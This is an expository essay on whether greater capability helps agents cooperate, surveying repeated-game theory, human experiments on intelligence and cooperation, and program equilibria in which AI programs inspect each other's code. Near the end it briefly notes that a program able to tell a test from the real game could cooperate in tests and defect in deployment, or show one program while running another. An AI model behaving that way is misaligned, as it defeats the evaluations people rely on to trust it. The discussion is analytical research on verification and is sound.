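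Some negotiators even miss outcomes that both sides prefer. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes a simulation by Thompson with eight issues, in which the parties wanted exactly the same outcome on two. Yet 39% of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two, and some of those who did agree believed they had beaten the other side. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found such failures to be pervasive. It also found that knowing their interests were compatible did not always stop people from settling for a worse outcome.

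Distrust also makes cooperative solutions harder to find. In a study that Bazerman describes, Ross and Stillinger asked Americans to judge a proposal for reducing nuclear arms. When the interviewer attributed it to the Soviet leader Gorbachev, 56% thought it strongly favoured the Soviet Union. When the interviewer implied that President Reagan had proposed it, only 27% thought it favoured the Soviet Union. It can be reasonable to treat a proposal's source as evidence, because a rival is likely to suggest terms that suit it, but those terms may suit the other side too.

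Two negotiators could avoid many of these errors by telling each other their priorities, but they often have good reason not to. If B admits to caring mostly about Y, A can pretend to care about it too and demand X plus half of Y. B may accept if the alternative is no deal, which would give A 90 and B only 35. Fearon described this incentive to misrepresent in disputes between states, but it can also spoil a trade when nobody is threatening to fight.

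People can sometimes infer priorities from behaviour. *Emotions as strategic information* (Pietroni, van Kleef and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which 98 students sold computers to a simulated buyer. The students could earn up to 33 points on the hard disk and 17 on the monitor. Some saw the buyer react happily to their offers on the disk and angrily to their offers on the monitor, which suggested that the buyer cared more about the monitor. These students became less likely to assume that their interests were opposed to the buyer's, and more willing to trade one issue for the other. When the reactions were reversed, that mistaken assumption grew stronger. A second experiment with pictures of facial expressions gave the same pattern. However, a buyer who understood how sellers interpret anger could fake it.

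More thinking power on one side may help both sides. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, found that joint profit rose when at least one party was a team rather than an individual. Teams found more trades, and their presence led negotiators to exchange more information and judge the other side's interests more accurately. The number of people was not all that mattered, since teams of friends did worse than teams of people who weren't friends.

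Finding a trade that benefits both sides takes effort, so negotiators also need a reason to keep looking. In a review of negotiation research, De Dreu (2014) reports that people reached more mutually beneficial agreements when they cared strongly about both their own results and the other side's. Those who cared only about the other side might give way too soon to discover a trade, while those who cared only about themselves might try to win every issue.

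### When both players know the last round

In the three-round game, an agent could earn 11 by cooperating twice and then defecting. If both agents think of this plan, both defect in round 3. Then neither has a reason to cooperate in round 2, because the other will defect in round 3 whatever happens. Once they expect defection in round 2 as well, the same reasoning applies to round 1.

The table shows how this lowers their payoffs. It assumes that each player also defects in every round after the other's first defection.

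| When both players start to defect | Each earns | A player who alone starts one round earlier earns |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9 | 11 |
| Round 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Round 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Round 1 | 3 | – |

A player who alone takes an extra step of reasoning gains 2 points, but if both players take it, each loses 2. Two players who stop at the thought that cooperation earns more points in the long run score 9 each, while two who follow the argument to its end score 3 each. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It applies to any known number of rounds, so in a game of 100 rounds two perfect reasoners would score 100 each instead of 300.

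This is a serious problem for the capability claim, because the players' intelligence destroys their cooperation. It also conflicts with experiments, in which people usually cooperate for at least part of the game. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that these people could be reasoning perfectly well, so their cooperation doesn't have to come from a failure to reason far enough.

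Backward induction requires both players to be rational and their rationality to be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Kreps and colleagues relaxed the common knowledge condition slightly. In their model, A is rational, but B thinks there is a small probability *q* that A can only play tit-for-tat.

B now has a reason to try cooperating. It can cooperate until A defects and then defect for the rest of the game. If A is rational and defects, B loses at most 1 point compared with constant mutual defection, because it gets 0 instead of 1 in a single round. If A plays tit-for-tat, B gains 2 points in every round. With *q* at 10% and 100 rounds to play, the average gain from that possibility is 20 points, far more than the possible loss.

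A, in turn, has a reason to behave as if it could only play tit-for-tat. If A defects right after B has cooperated, B learns that A is rational. Backward induction then leads both to defect, and each gets 1 point in every remaining round. A therefore protects its reputation while enough rounds remain to make this worthwhile. Near the end, the 5 points from defecting are worth more to A than the few rounds of cooperation left.

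Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on *q* and the payoffs, but not on the length of the game. Under their formula and the payoffs used here, A plays tit-for-tat as long as more than 6/*q* + 2 rounds remain. If *q* is 10%, that is 62 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the players would cooperate for at least the first 937 in any equilibrium that can't be replaced by one better for both. If *q* is only 1%, the limit rises to 602 rounds, so there might be no cooperation at all in a shorter game. These limits are deliberately cautious, and Kreps and colleagues note that actual defection may begin much later.

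Even a more indirect doubt can lead to cooperation. Suppose B knows that A is rational, but A isn't sure that B knows. A still plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving B, and B pretends to be deceived because it also benefits. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can also make cooperation possible.

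Some doubts support cooperation less reliably. In a second model, Kreps and colleagues let each player suspect that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation. Long cooperation is then an equilibrium, but so is constant defection, and the players cooperate only if each expects the other to. If only one player has this suspicion, cooperation disappears.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 theory on people and found that it predicted their behaviour well. Nachbar (1989), however, simulated evolution in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* and found that exploiters eventually wiped out cooperation in a game of fixed length, although it could flourish for long periods first. Nachbar also argued that a famous simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod had favoured cooperation because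 it left out some possible strategies.

In the 1982 reply, very good reasoners can therefore cooperate because they are slightly unsure about each other. If greater capability let them understand each other so well that it became common knowledge that they were rational and which round was the last, they would need another way to cooperate, such as binding promises.

### Which abilities also help a cheat?

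Patience is the ability that most clearly favours cooperation in a repeated game, because a patient player gives more weight to the future benefits of keeping a partner. Recognising partners and remembering what they did also help, since cheats do best among people who forget. Telling accidents from betrayals helps too, because a player can then forgive accidents without encouraging betrayal.

Understanding what another party wants and expects has more mixed effects on cooperation. It lets A find the trade worth 80 and 70, but also press for the deal worth 90 and 35. It also helps a false cooperator judge how long to behave well before defecting. Planning has mixed effects too, because an agent that can see the value of a long relationship can also see when the relationship is about to end.

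Recognition can also make cooperation more selective. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) simulated contests between 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which successful strategies spread through a population. Strategies with long memories did well. Some strategies that the researchers trained by simulated evolution developed a "handshake", a pattern of moves by which a strategy recognises copies of itself. The strategies best at keeping outsiders from taking over relied on this handshake. Greater ability helped these players cooperate with their own kind and resist other strategies.

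## Do more intelligent people cooperate more and fight less?

If the capability claim is right, people who reason better should cooperate more in repeated games. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) tested this in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. Better reasoners cooperated far more in some games, but there was no difference in others.

### Sorting players by a reasoning test

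Participants, mostly students at the University of Warwick, first took a version of Raven's matrices, a test in which each question shows a grid of shapes with one missing. They had 30 seconds to pick the missing shape in each of 30 grids. The researchers put people who scored above the median in one session and the rest in another. On a later day, the members of each session played repeated games with one another. The researchers did not tell participants how they had formed the groups, and of the roughly 100 they asked afterwards, only one or two guessed.

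The main game was a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each got 48 units, and if both defected, each got 25. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing, so it lasted four rounds on average. When a game ended, everyone started a new one with a different anonymous partner.

The 66 people in the high-scoring sessions and the 64 in the low-scoring sessions cooperated at similar rates in their first five games. By the end, the high-scoring groups cooperated 80 to 90% of the time and the low-scoring groups about 40%. The two groups were equally likely to say they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, so a difference in goodwill probably doesn't explain the gap.

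Proto and colleagues also grouped people by personality in some sessions. More agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but most of this advantage faded with experience. More conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because their members were cautious and cooperating exposed them to betrayal. These results fit Dafoe's distinction between a cooperative disposition and cooperative skill well, since agreeableness mainly affected cooperation at the start and reasoning ability affected how much people cooperated once they had experience.

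### The games in which the gap disappeared

The researchers varied both the game and the chance of another round.

| Game | Chance of another round | Immediate gain from breaking a working arrangement | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.75 | 2 units | Large |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.5 | 2 units | None, apart from one session |
| Battle of the sexes with a compromise | 0.75 | 4 units | High scorers compromised more |
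| Stag hunt | 0.75 | None | None |
| Battle of the sexes | 0.75 | None | Similar earnings, but high scorers took turns more |

In the battle of the sexes game, two players earn nothing unless they coordinate, and when they do, one gets 48 and the other 25. The fair solution is to take turns getting 48. In the version with a compromise, both can get 48, but either can take 52 and leave the other with 12.

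The result for the shorter prisoner's dilemma is the most informative. With grim trigger, cooperation is an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least (50 − 48) / (50 − 25) = 0.08, which both versions easily exceed. But a player may also meet someone who always defects. When the chance of another round is 0.75, the game lasts four rounds on average. Over four rounds, grim trigger earns 192 against a partner who reciprocates, while constant defection earns 125. Against a constant defector, grim trigger earns 87 and constant defection earns 100. A player who tries cooperating therefore gains 67 if the partner reciprocates and loses 13 if the partner always defects, so the player should try it if at least 16% of partners reciprocate.

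When the chance of another round is 0.5, the average game lasts two rounds. The possible gain shrinks to 21 while the possible loss is still 13, so at least 38% of partners must reciprocate for cooperation to break even. Late in these sessions, Proto and colleagues estimated that about 40% of players in the high-scoring groups used reciprocal strategies, compared with 23% in the low-scoring groups. The high scorers were close to the threshold, and the low scorers did better by defecting. Whether intelligent players cooperated depended on the circumstances.

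The exception was one high-scoring session in which cooperation kept rising. The researchers treated it as an anomaly, but it is a quarter of the evidence, since there were only four high-scoring sessions of this kind. Able groups may sometimes reach cooperation even when the odds are marginal.

### Do mistakes explain the gap?

Proto and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to errors in carrying out a strategy. After a round in which both players had cooperated, low scorers were more likely to defect. None of the strategies they identified calls for this. Defecting at that point gains the player 2 units, worth less than a penny, and risks losing 23 units in every later round with that partner.

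The researchers compare these defections to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. Psychologists have found this more often in people with lower test scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, players defected after only about 2.5% of rounds of mutual cooperation, but a single defection can set off retaliation. People who have met defectors are also less willing to cooperate with their next partner. In the stag hunt, breaking the arrangement brings no immediate gain, and both groups kept to it almost perfectly.

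This account is persuasive for the comparison between games, but "error" can mean several things. Some players may have defected deliberately, hoping that the round would be the last. By the end of the longer prisoner's dilemma, an estimated 44% of players in the low-scoring groups always defected, which is a strategy rather than a slip. Constant defection earned about 29 units a round in those groups, while a reciprocal strategy would have earned about 36. Early slips could have taught these players to expect defection, but they may also have misjudged which strategy would earn more.

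Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) studied what happens when people of different ability play together in a later paper, *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They recruited 214 people in Heidelberg, separated about half of them by test score and mixed the rest. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs and 0.75 chance of another round as in the earlier experiment. This time the low-scoring groups also learned to cooperate, though more slowly and less completely than the high-scoring groups, so the 40% in the earlier experiment wasn't a fixed limit.

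Mixing high and low scorers raised average earnings. Low scorers gained from playing with high scorers, who did somewhat worse than they would have done among themselves. High scorers were also less likely to cooperate after a partner defected in mixed groups than when they played only with other high scorers.

The paper's model separates two kinds of mistake. A player may lose track of what the strategy requires after the partner's last move, or may know what to do and choose the wrong action. Lower scorers made more mistakes of both kinds, though the link was stronger for losing track. Forgiveness helps less as these mistakes become more common, because a forgiven partner is less likely to return to steady cooperation. In the extreme case, the partner's moves are effectively random and neither reward nor punishment can influence them, so the best reply is to defect every time.

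People seem to be more lenient when a mistake is nobody's fault. Proto and colleagues cite an experiment by Fudenberg and others in which players became more lenient when the experimenters sometimes changed a player's move at random. This may be because punishment can make a careless partner more careful but can't make a random device more reliable.

Knowing about a difference in ability can itself reduce cooperation. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that players cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they learned each other's test results. More intelligent players trusted lower-scoring partners less. In a version of the battle of the sexes where the two outcomes were not very unequal, they also tried to force the one they preferred. The benefits of mixing in Heidelberg may therefore have depended partly on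 players not knowing how intelligent their partners were.

### College test scores as a stand-in for intelligence

Older experiments agree with the evidence from Warwick and Heidelberg. Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, collected repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a college admissions test. Jones suggested that more intelligent groups are more patient and perceptive, the qualities Axelrod recommended for creating cooperation.

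The analysis covers 36 experiments with thousands of participants, but it doesn't measure any participant's intelligence. The students who volunteered may not have been typical of their university. Universities with high SAT scores also tend to have richer students, and their students may know each other better or trust each other more for reasons unrelated to how well they reason. Any of these differences could produce the effect.

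Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel avoided part of this problem by giving the players a Raven's test. A pair's average score helped predict how often both players cooperated, and high scorers were more likely to return a partner's cooperation in the second round. High and low scorers may still have differed in other ways, but these findings make it much less likely that Jones's result was due only to differences between universities.

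### When there is no next round

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, people who understand the game better have more reason to defect, unless they care about the other player or about behaving decently. Roughly half of players cooperate anyway.

*Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports the result in its title and suggests that it arises because human brains evolved in a world where few encounters were truly anonymous, and intelligent people more easily grasp that the game is anonymous. But intelligence doesn't always make people more selfish when they won't deal with each other again. Burks and others had trainee truck drivers play a one-shot trust game, in which one player decides how much to send and the other decides how much to send back. Drivers with higher IQ scores sent more when they moved first. When they moved second, they returned more to generous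 partners and less to stingy ones.

Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) varied how long people thought before deciding whether to cooperate. Four anonymous players each chose how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Each dollar contributed produced two dollars for the group but returned only 50 cents to the contributor. People told to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least that long. Rand and colleagues argued that cooperation usually benefits people in daily life and becomes a habit, which they can override if they have time to notice that the game is different.

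In the *Registered replication report* (2017), 21 laboratories repeated one of these experiments. People who met the time limits contributed 10.37 percentage points more under pressure than after a delay, compared with 15.31 points in the original. But this comparison excluded about two thirds of the people under time pressure because they missed the deadline. With everyone included, the difference was −0.37 points, or practically zero.

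Leaving out slow participants can make time pressure appear to increase cooperation when it doesn't. Suppose generous people decide quickly and less generous people take longer. Excluding everyone who missed the ten-second limit then removes many of the less generous people from the hurried group, but hardly any from the group that had to wait. According to the replication, the results fitted this kind of selection and gave no sign that time pressure caused people to cooperate.

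A 2020 meta-analysis by Kvarven and others combined 82 experiments that encouraged people, in different ways, to rely on intuition. It found a small average increase in cooperation, but no clear effect without the six experiments that told people to follow their emotions. It is therefore doubtful that thinking longer makes people less generous. These experiments also offer only indirect evidence about intelligence, because they changed how people made a decision rather than how well they could reason.

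### Did better reasoning reduce violence?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that most kinds of violence have declined over the centuries, partly because of an "escalator of reason". He says people who think abstractly can see their own interests as one set among many, notice that a cycle of revenge harms both sides, and treat violence as a problem to solve instead of a contest to win.

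Pinker connects this to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century, which was especially large in tests of abstract reasoning. He cites Jones's analysis and the experiment with truck drivers as evidence that societies may become more cooperative as they become smarter. He also gives much of the credit to causes other than reason, including effective governments and trade.

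The timing of the fall in violence only loosely matches the rise in IQ scores. Homicide in western Europe had already fallen by a factor of ten or more before IQ tests existed. Both world wars happened in the century when scores rose, and violent crime increased in many Western countries from the 1960s to the 1980s while scores were still rising. Pinker acknowledges these reversals, but they make it hard to attribute any particular fall in violence to reasoning ability.

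The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) question whether war has declined at all. Most wars kill relatively few people and a handful kill tens of millions, so the total depends heavily on the rarest wars. An average taken over a period without one will be far too low. They studied data on two thousand years of armed conflict and found that the gaps between large wars looked random, with no sign of getting longer.

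Suppose that wars with more than ten million deaths break out at random, at a constant average rate of one per century. The chance of going 80 years without one is then about 45%, so a gap as long as the one since 1945 would not be unusual.

Pinker had answered an earlier version of this objection from Taleb in 2012. He said that his book discusses at length how the size of wars varies, and that he was describing what had happened and did not rule out another great war. He also said that much of his evidence concerns homicide, judicial torture and other violence that doesn't depend on a few enormous events. This reply works well for homicide, where the decline is large and steady. It is weaker for wars between great powers, which matter most for claims about peaceful settlement. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, estimated in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another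 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from the earlier pattern.

### Separating intelligence from institutions and wealth

Intelligent people have also planned and run very large wars. Before the main Nuremberg trial, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave the Nazi leaders an IQ test. Nearly all scored above average, and Hermann Göring scored 138. The scores are a poor guide to their judgement. Intelligence also helps a government raise an army, supply it and design its weapons, so even if it makes wars less frequent, it may make them more destructive.

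Germany's later history suggests that countries can go from war to lasting peace without their people becoming much more intelligent. Germany and France fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945 and have been at peace since. The people of 1955 were not much cleverer than those of 1935, and many were the same people. Defeat, occupation, new constitutions, trade and a common Soviet threat had changed their situation.

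Comparisons between countries can't easily isolate intelligence, because schooling, income and stable government tend to occur together. The political scientist Clayton Thyne (2006) found that countries with more children in school were less likely to have a civil war, after allowing for income and democracy. But a government that can run schools can probably also police its territory, and parents may resent that government less.

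A better test would use something that raised reasoning ability while laws and governments stayed the same. American producers began adding iodine to table salt in 1924, and children born afterwards in iodine-poor regions grew up with higher test scores than those born just before. Researchers could compare the two groups' rates of violent crime, although the later group may also have been healthier and earned more. The removal of lead from petrol would be a weaker test, since lead harms self-control as well as reasoning.

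None of these tests would settle the question for wars, which leaders start. Pinker reports that American presidents with higher estimated IQs presided over fewer battle deaths, but there have been so few presidents and large wars that two or three cases could decide the result. It would be more useful to compare many leaders who faced similar disputes with similar armies and advisers, and see whether the better reasoners reached settlements more often. Even then, countries that were already peaceful might be more likely to choose able leaders.

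### Would the same hold for other kinds of agent?

The calculations behind the experiments don't depend on the players being human. Firms, states or machines with the same payoffs and a 0.75 chance of another round would also need at least 16% of their partners to reciprocate. Any agents that rarely make mistakes can forgive without losing much, while a careless population will tend to become harsher.

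Besides these calculations, the human results depend on both groups' willingness to try cooperation before they knew anything about their partners. The able players built on this initial cooperation. Agents that all began by defecting might never discover that reciprocity would benefit them, however quickly they learned. The differences in ability were also modest, with estimated IQs in the Heidelberg experiment ranging from 76 to 127, so the results are weak evidence about agents whose abilities differ much more.

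High scorers didn't seem to exploit low scorers in mixed groups, but they had little opportunity to. Betraying a partner gained a player 2 units and at worst left the partner with 12 units for one round, after which the partner could retaliate. No player could seize another's earnings or remove a partner from the game, so the experiments don't show whether high scorers would do these things if they could.

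## Can agents that inspect each other agree where people cannot?

People can promise to cooperate, but they can't prove that they will by letting others inspect their minds. By contrast, anyone who has a computer program's code can study it before the program acts. This could matter most in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where better reasoning alone gives selfish players no reason to cooperate.

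Suppose A and B each write a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. In the ordinary game, A gains by switching to defection because B's choice stays the same. Here, A can switch only by submitting a different program, and B's program can react to the change. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither party would gain by replacing only its own program.

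### A program that cooperates only with its copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how this works with a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit this program, both cooperate and get 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither has a reason to switch programs, even though they play only once and no court enforces anything.

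The program is weak because it compares texts, not behaviour. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that one irrelevant change, such as an added comment, makes the two programs defect against each other. The same happens if A and B write the same rule in different programming languages. They could add a list of other acceptable programs, but Barasz and colleagues object that somebody would have to decide beforehand which programs belong on it. Two parties that had never been in contact would almost certainly fail to match.

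### Cooperating when there is a proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. It could run the other program to see what it chooses, but if both programs did this, each would run the other forever. Barasz and colleagues avoided this loop with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

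It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that both might search in vain and defect. In fact they cooperate, because of a 1955 result in logic called Löb's theorem. The argument goes as follows:

1. Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. Suppose S has a proof. Each program can then find a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true.
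3. Step 2 relies only on the programs' code, so the proof system can go through the same reasoning. It can prove the sentence "if S has a proof, then S is true".
4. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this sentence about S can also prove S.
5. S therefore has a proof. Both programs find what they need and cooperate.

Step 4 looks suspicious, since knowing that a proof would be reliable doesn't normally help anyone find one. The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then S is true". Suppose L has a proof. By checking that proof, the system can also prove that L has a proof. Together these give a proof of S, so by step 3, S is true. This shows that if L has a proof, then S is true, which is L itself. L therefore has a proof, so S is true.

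FairBots can recognise each other even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different systems of logic, but they need enough time to search for proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) studies a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length. This version still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

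The result also depends on what the programs try to prove. Duclaux and colleagues examine a program that cooperates *unless* it can prove that the other will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. The five steps also work when S is "both programs defect", so each program finds a proof that the other will defect. When this program meets the length-limited FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects. A programmer who relied on common sense could easily get both cases wrong.

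FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, which earns its owner 3 when defecting would have earned 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds an additional proof that the other program would defect against a constant defector. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against unconditional cooperators. The extra reasoning makes it better than FairBot at exploiting those programs, but no better at cooperating.

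### Running the other program without an endless loop

Proofs about arbitrary programs are hard to find, and some don't exist. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. Analysing the code worked so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored it and played at random.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a simpler program. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move.

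Suppose both players submit this program and ε is 0.05. A's program usually runs B's, which usually runs A's again, and so on. On each run there is a 5% chance that the program cooperates without running the other, so the chain ends after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the choice of the program it ran, so both players always cooperate.

The random step also helps a constant defector, which gets 5 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2. This is still far below the 3 it would get by cooperating.

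The table shows what each program does against four opponents.

| Opponent | Exact-copy program | FairBot | PrudentBot | Oesterheld's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of itself | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Its own code with a comment added | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| A constant cooperator | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
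| A constant defector | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects 95% of the time |

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* why programs that run their opponents are relatively robust. Such programs treat opponents that behave identically the same way. Oesterheld found in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that his program and FairBot cooperate with each other. Two parties can therefore cooperate without first agreeing on a method, which the exact-copy program doesn't allow.

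### Many stable deals, and no way to choose among them

The same methods work outside the prisoner's dilemma. In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Kalai, Kalai and colleagues studied conditional commitments in general, where each party binds itself to an action that depends on the other's commitment. They proved that such commitments can sustain any possible outcome that is better for each party than what it can secure alone. Tennenholtz had proved a similar result for programs.

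Conditional commitments also exist outside computing. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives as examples legal contracts, which bind each side only if the other signs, and shops' promises to match a competitor's lower price. If every shop makes this promise, none can win customers by undercutting the others, so they can all charge what a monopolist would, and their cooperation comes at their customers' expense.

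The theorem supports the capability claim because it shows that parties with the right kind of commitment can avoid an outcome that is bad for both. But it permits many outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can secure 1 by defecting, so any possible deal that gives both more than 1 can be an equilibrium. Suppose A always cooperates and B cooperates only 40% of the time. A gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average, and B gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. Each program can enforce this deal by defecting if the other departs from it. A would get at most 1 by departing from the deal, so it does better to accept 1.2.

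The deal with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium, as are the equal split of 3 each and two programs that always defect. The theorem gives no reason to expect one of these over another, and if A's program accepts only one deal while B's accepts only a different one, both may end up defecting. Inspection helps the parties keep a deal, but they still have to agree on its terms, over which their interests conflict.

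Competition between programs might narrow the choice. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with above-average scores became more common. With a library of eight programs, universal defection was also an equilibrium, but every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. With ten programs, 97.5% did. However, the researchers picked the programs, and a different library might include one that holds out for 4.2.

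### Proving strength without giving it away

So far A and B have known each other's payoffs. Parties with private information may fight because neither can believe what the other claims about its strength. Reading the other side's program doesn't help if the program doesn't contain that information.

If a strong party could prove its strength without harming itself, it would do so. Others would then infer that anyone who stayed silent was weak, and the uncertainty would disappear. But providing proof can be dangerous. Suppose A and B dispute a prize of 100, and war would cost A 10 and B 15. There is a 20% chance that A has a secret weapon, which would raise its probability of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. If B learned how the weapon worked, it could build a defence that brought A's probability back to 0.5.

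| | A expects from war | B expects from war |
|---|---|---|
| A has no weapon, or B has built a defence | 40 | 35 |
| A has the weapon and B has no defence | 70 | 5 |

Suppose B can make one final offer. If it offers slightly more than 40, an unarmed A accepts and an armed A fights, so B gets about 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 5 = 49 on average. If it offers slightly more than 70, A always accepts, but B keeps only about 30. B therefore makes the lower offer and runs a 20% risk of war. An armed A could avert the war by revealing the weapon, but B would then build the defence and still offer only about 40. A expects 70 from fighting if the weapon stays secret, so it doesn't reveal it.

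DiGiovanni and Clifton address this problem with programs that disclose information conditionally. A's program reveals the weapon only if B's code shows that it will respond in an agreed way. For example, the agreed response might be to pay A 80 if B's program confirms the weapon exists, and never to pass the design to B's engineers. An armed A then gets 80 instead of 70, and B gets 20 instead of 5. An unarmed A can't claim the 80 because it has no weapon to show, so it still accepts about 40. B's average rises from 49 to 52, and the parties never fight.

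People find this kind of exchange difficult because an inspector who has seen the weapon's design can't choose to forget it. A program can check a fact, report only the result and delete everything else. But A has to be sure that B's program does this, and B has to be sure that the weapon isn't a fake. B's program must also be able to judge evidence that B's engineers never examine.

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend Oesterheld's program to settings with private information. They prove that under certain conditions, the parties can reach outcomes to which no alternative would be better for both. As with Kalai's theorem, there can be many such outcomes, and the parties still have to choose one.

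### Building a successor together

Inspecting an existing agent may be harder than building a new one. Clifton and colleagues suggested that two AI systems could jointly create a successor to carry out their treaty. A more ambitious version would give the successor a weighted mix of both parties' goals and control of their resources. It would have no reason to betray either side, because it would value what each wanted.

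In the earlier example, two parties divide X and Y, which A values at 80 and 20 and B at 30 and 70. The successor maximises *w* times A's value plus (1 − *w*) times B's value. With *w* at 0.5, it gives X to A and Y to B, which is the efficient trade. Any weight between about 0.27 and 0.78 gives the same result, so the parties don't need to agree on the exact weight. Outside that range, one party gets both.

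Small changes in the weights can matter much more when both parties want the same thing. If X were $100 and each party valued every dollar equally, a successor with *w* at 0.51 would give A all the money. To divide the money, the parties would need to write the shares into the successor's goal, or describe goals in which each extra dollar matters less than the one before. For example, if each party's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its share, setting *w* to 0.6 gives A $60.

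The parties therefore still have to bargain over terms when they choose *w*. A could also exaggerate how much it cares about everything, since doubling its stated values has the same effect as doubling its weight relative to B's. In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Critch showed that parties who make different forecasts can do better than a fixed mix. Both would prefer a successor whose weights shift towards whichever party turns out to have predicted better, because each expects to be that party.

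A joint successor has a practical advantage because the parties can watch its construction from the start and keep its design simple enough for both to check, without exposing their own code. But they must still hand over control to it. If one party transfers its weapons first, the other can keep its own and take everything. They could transfer a tenth of their forces at a time, so that neither gains much by stopping at any stage, but this works only if each can count what the other still has.

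### Is the program on display the one that will act?

All these arrangements fail if A can show B one program and run another. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by assuming that both parties submit their programs to a shared computer, which runs exactly what they submit. Two rival states or firms would have to find such a computer, and neither would want to use one the other controlled.

How confident B must be that the program A shows is genuine depends on how bad a betrayal would be. Let *r* be the probability that it is genuine. Suppose a genuine program cooperates if B's program does, and a fake always defects. B gets 3*r* on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it should cooperate if *r* is above one third. But if a betrayal would leave B with −20 instead of 0, *r* must be above 21/23, or about 91%. A state that gives up its weapons after reading a rival's code could lose far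 more.

B also can't treat *r* as fixed. If A can fake its program without B noticing, A gains by doing so, and B should expect it. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if each party can change what its program does without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes in which neither chooses its program at random are those of the ordinary game. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, that means both defect.

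Testing the program solves the problem only if the program can't tell a test from the actual game. Otherwise it could cooperate in every test and defect in the game. Even a perfect copy of the code might not help much if the agent is a neural network, as most advanced AI systems are. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that such a network consists of millions or billions of numbers with no readable structure, and that very different sets of numbers can produce almost the same behaviour. A FairBot would therefore have nothing it could practically reason about.

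Alternatively, the parties can put the promise somewhere that neither can alter. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly. According to *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025), nobody can change such a contract after its release, and it can hold the parties' deposits and pay them out depending on what each does. This makes cooperation stable in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But the contract controls only the money inside it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that smart contracts can be used for events in the outside world only if they have a reliable source of data about those events.

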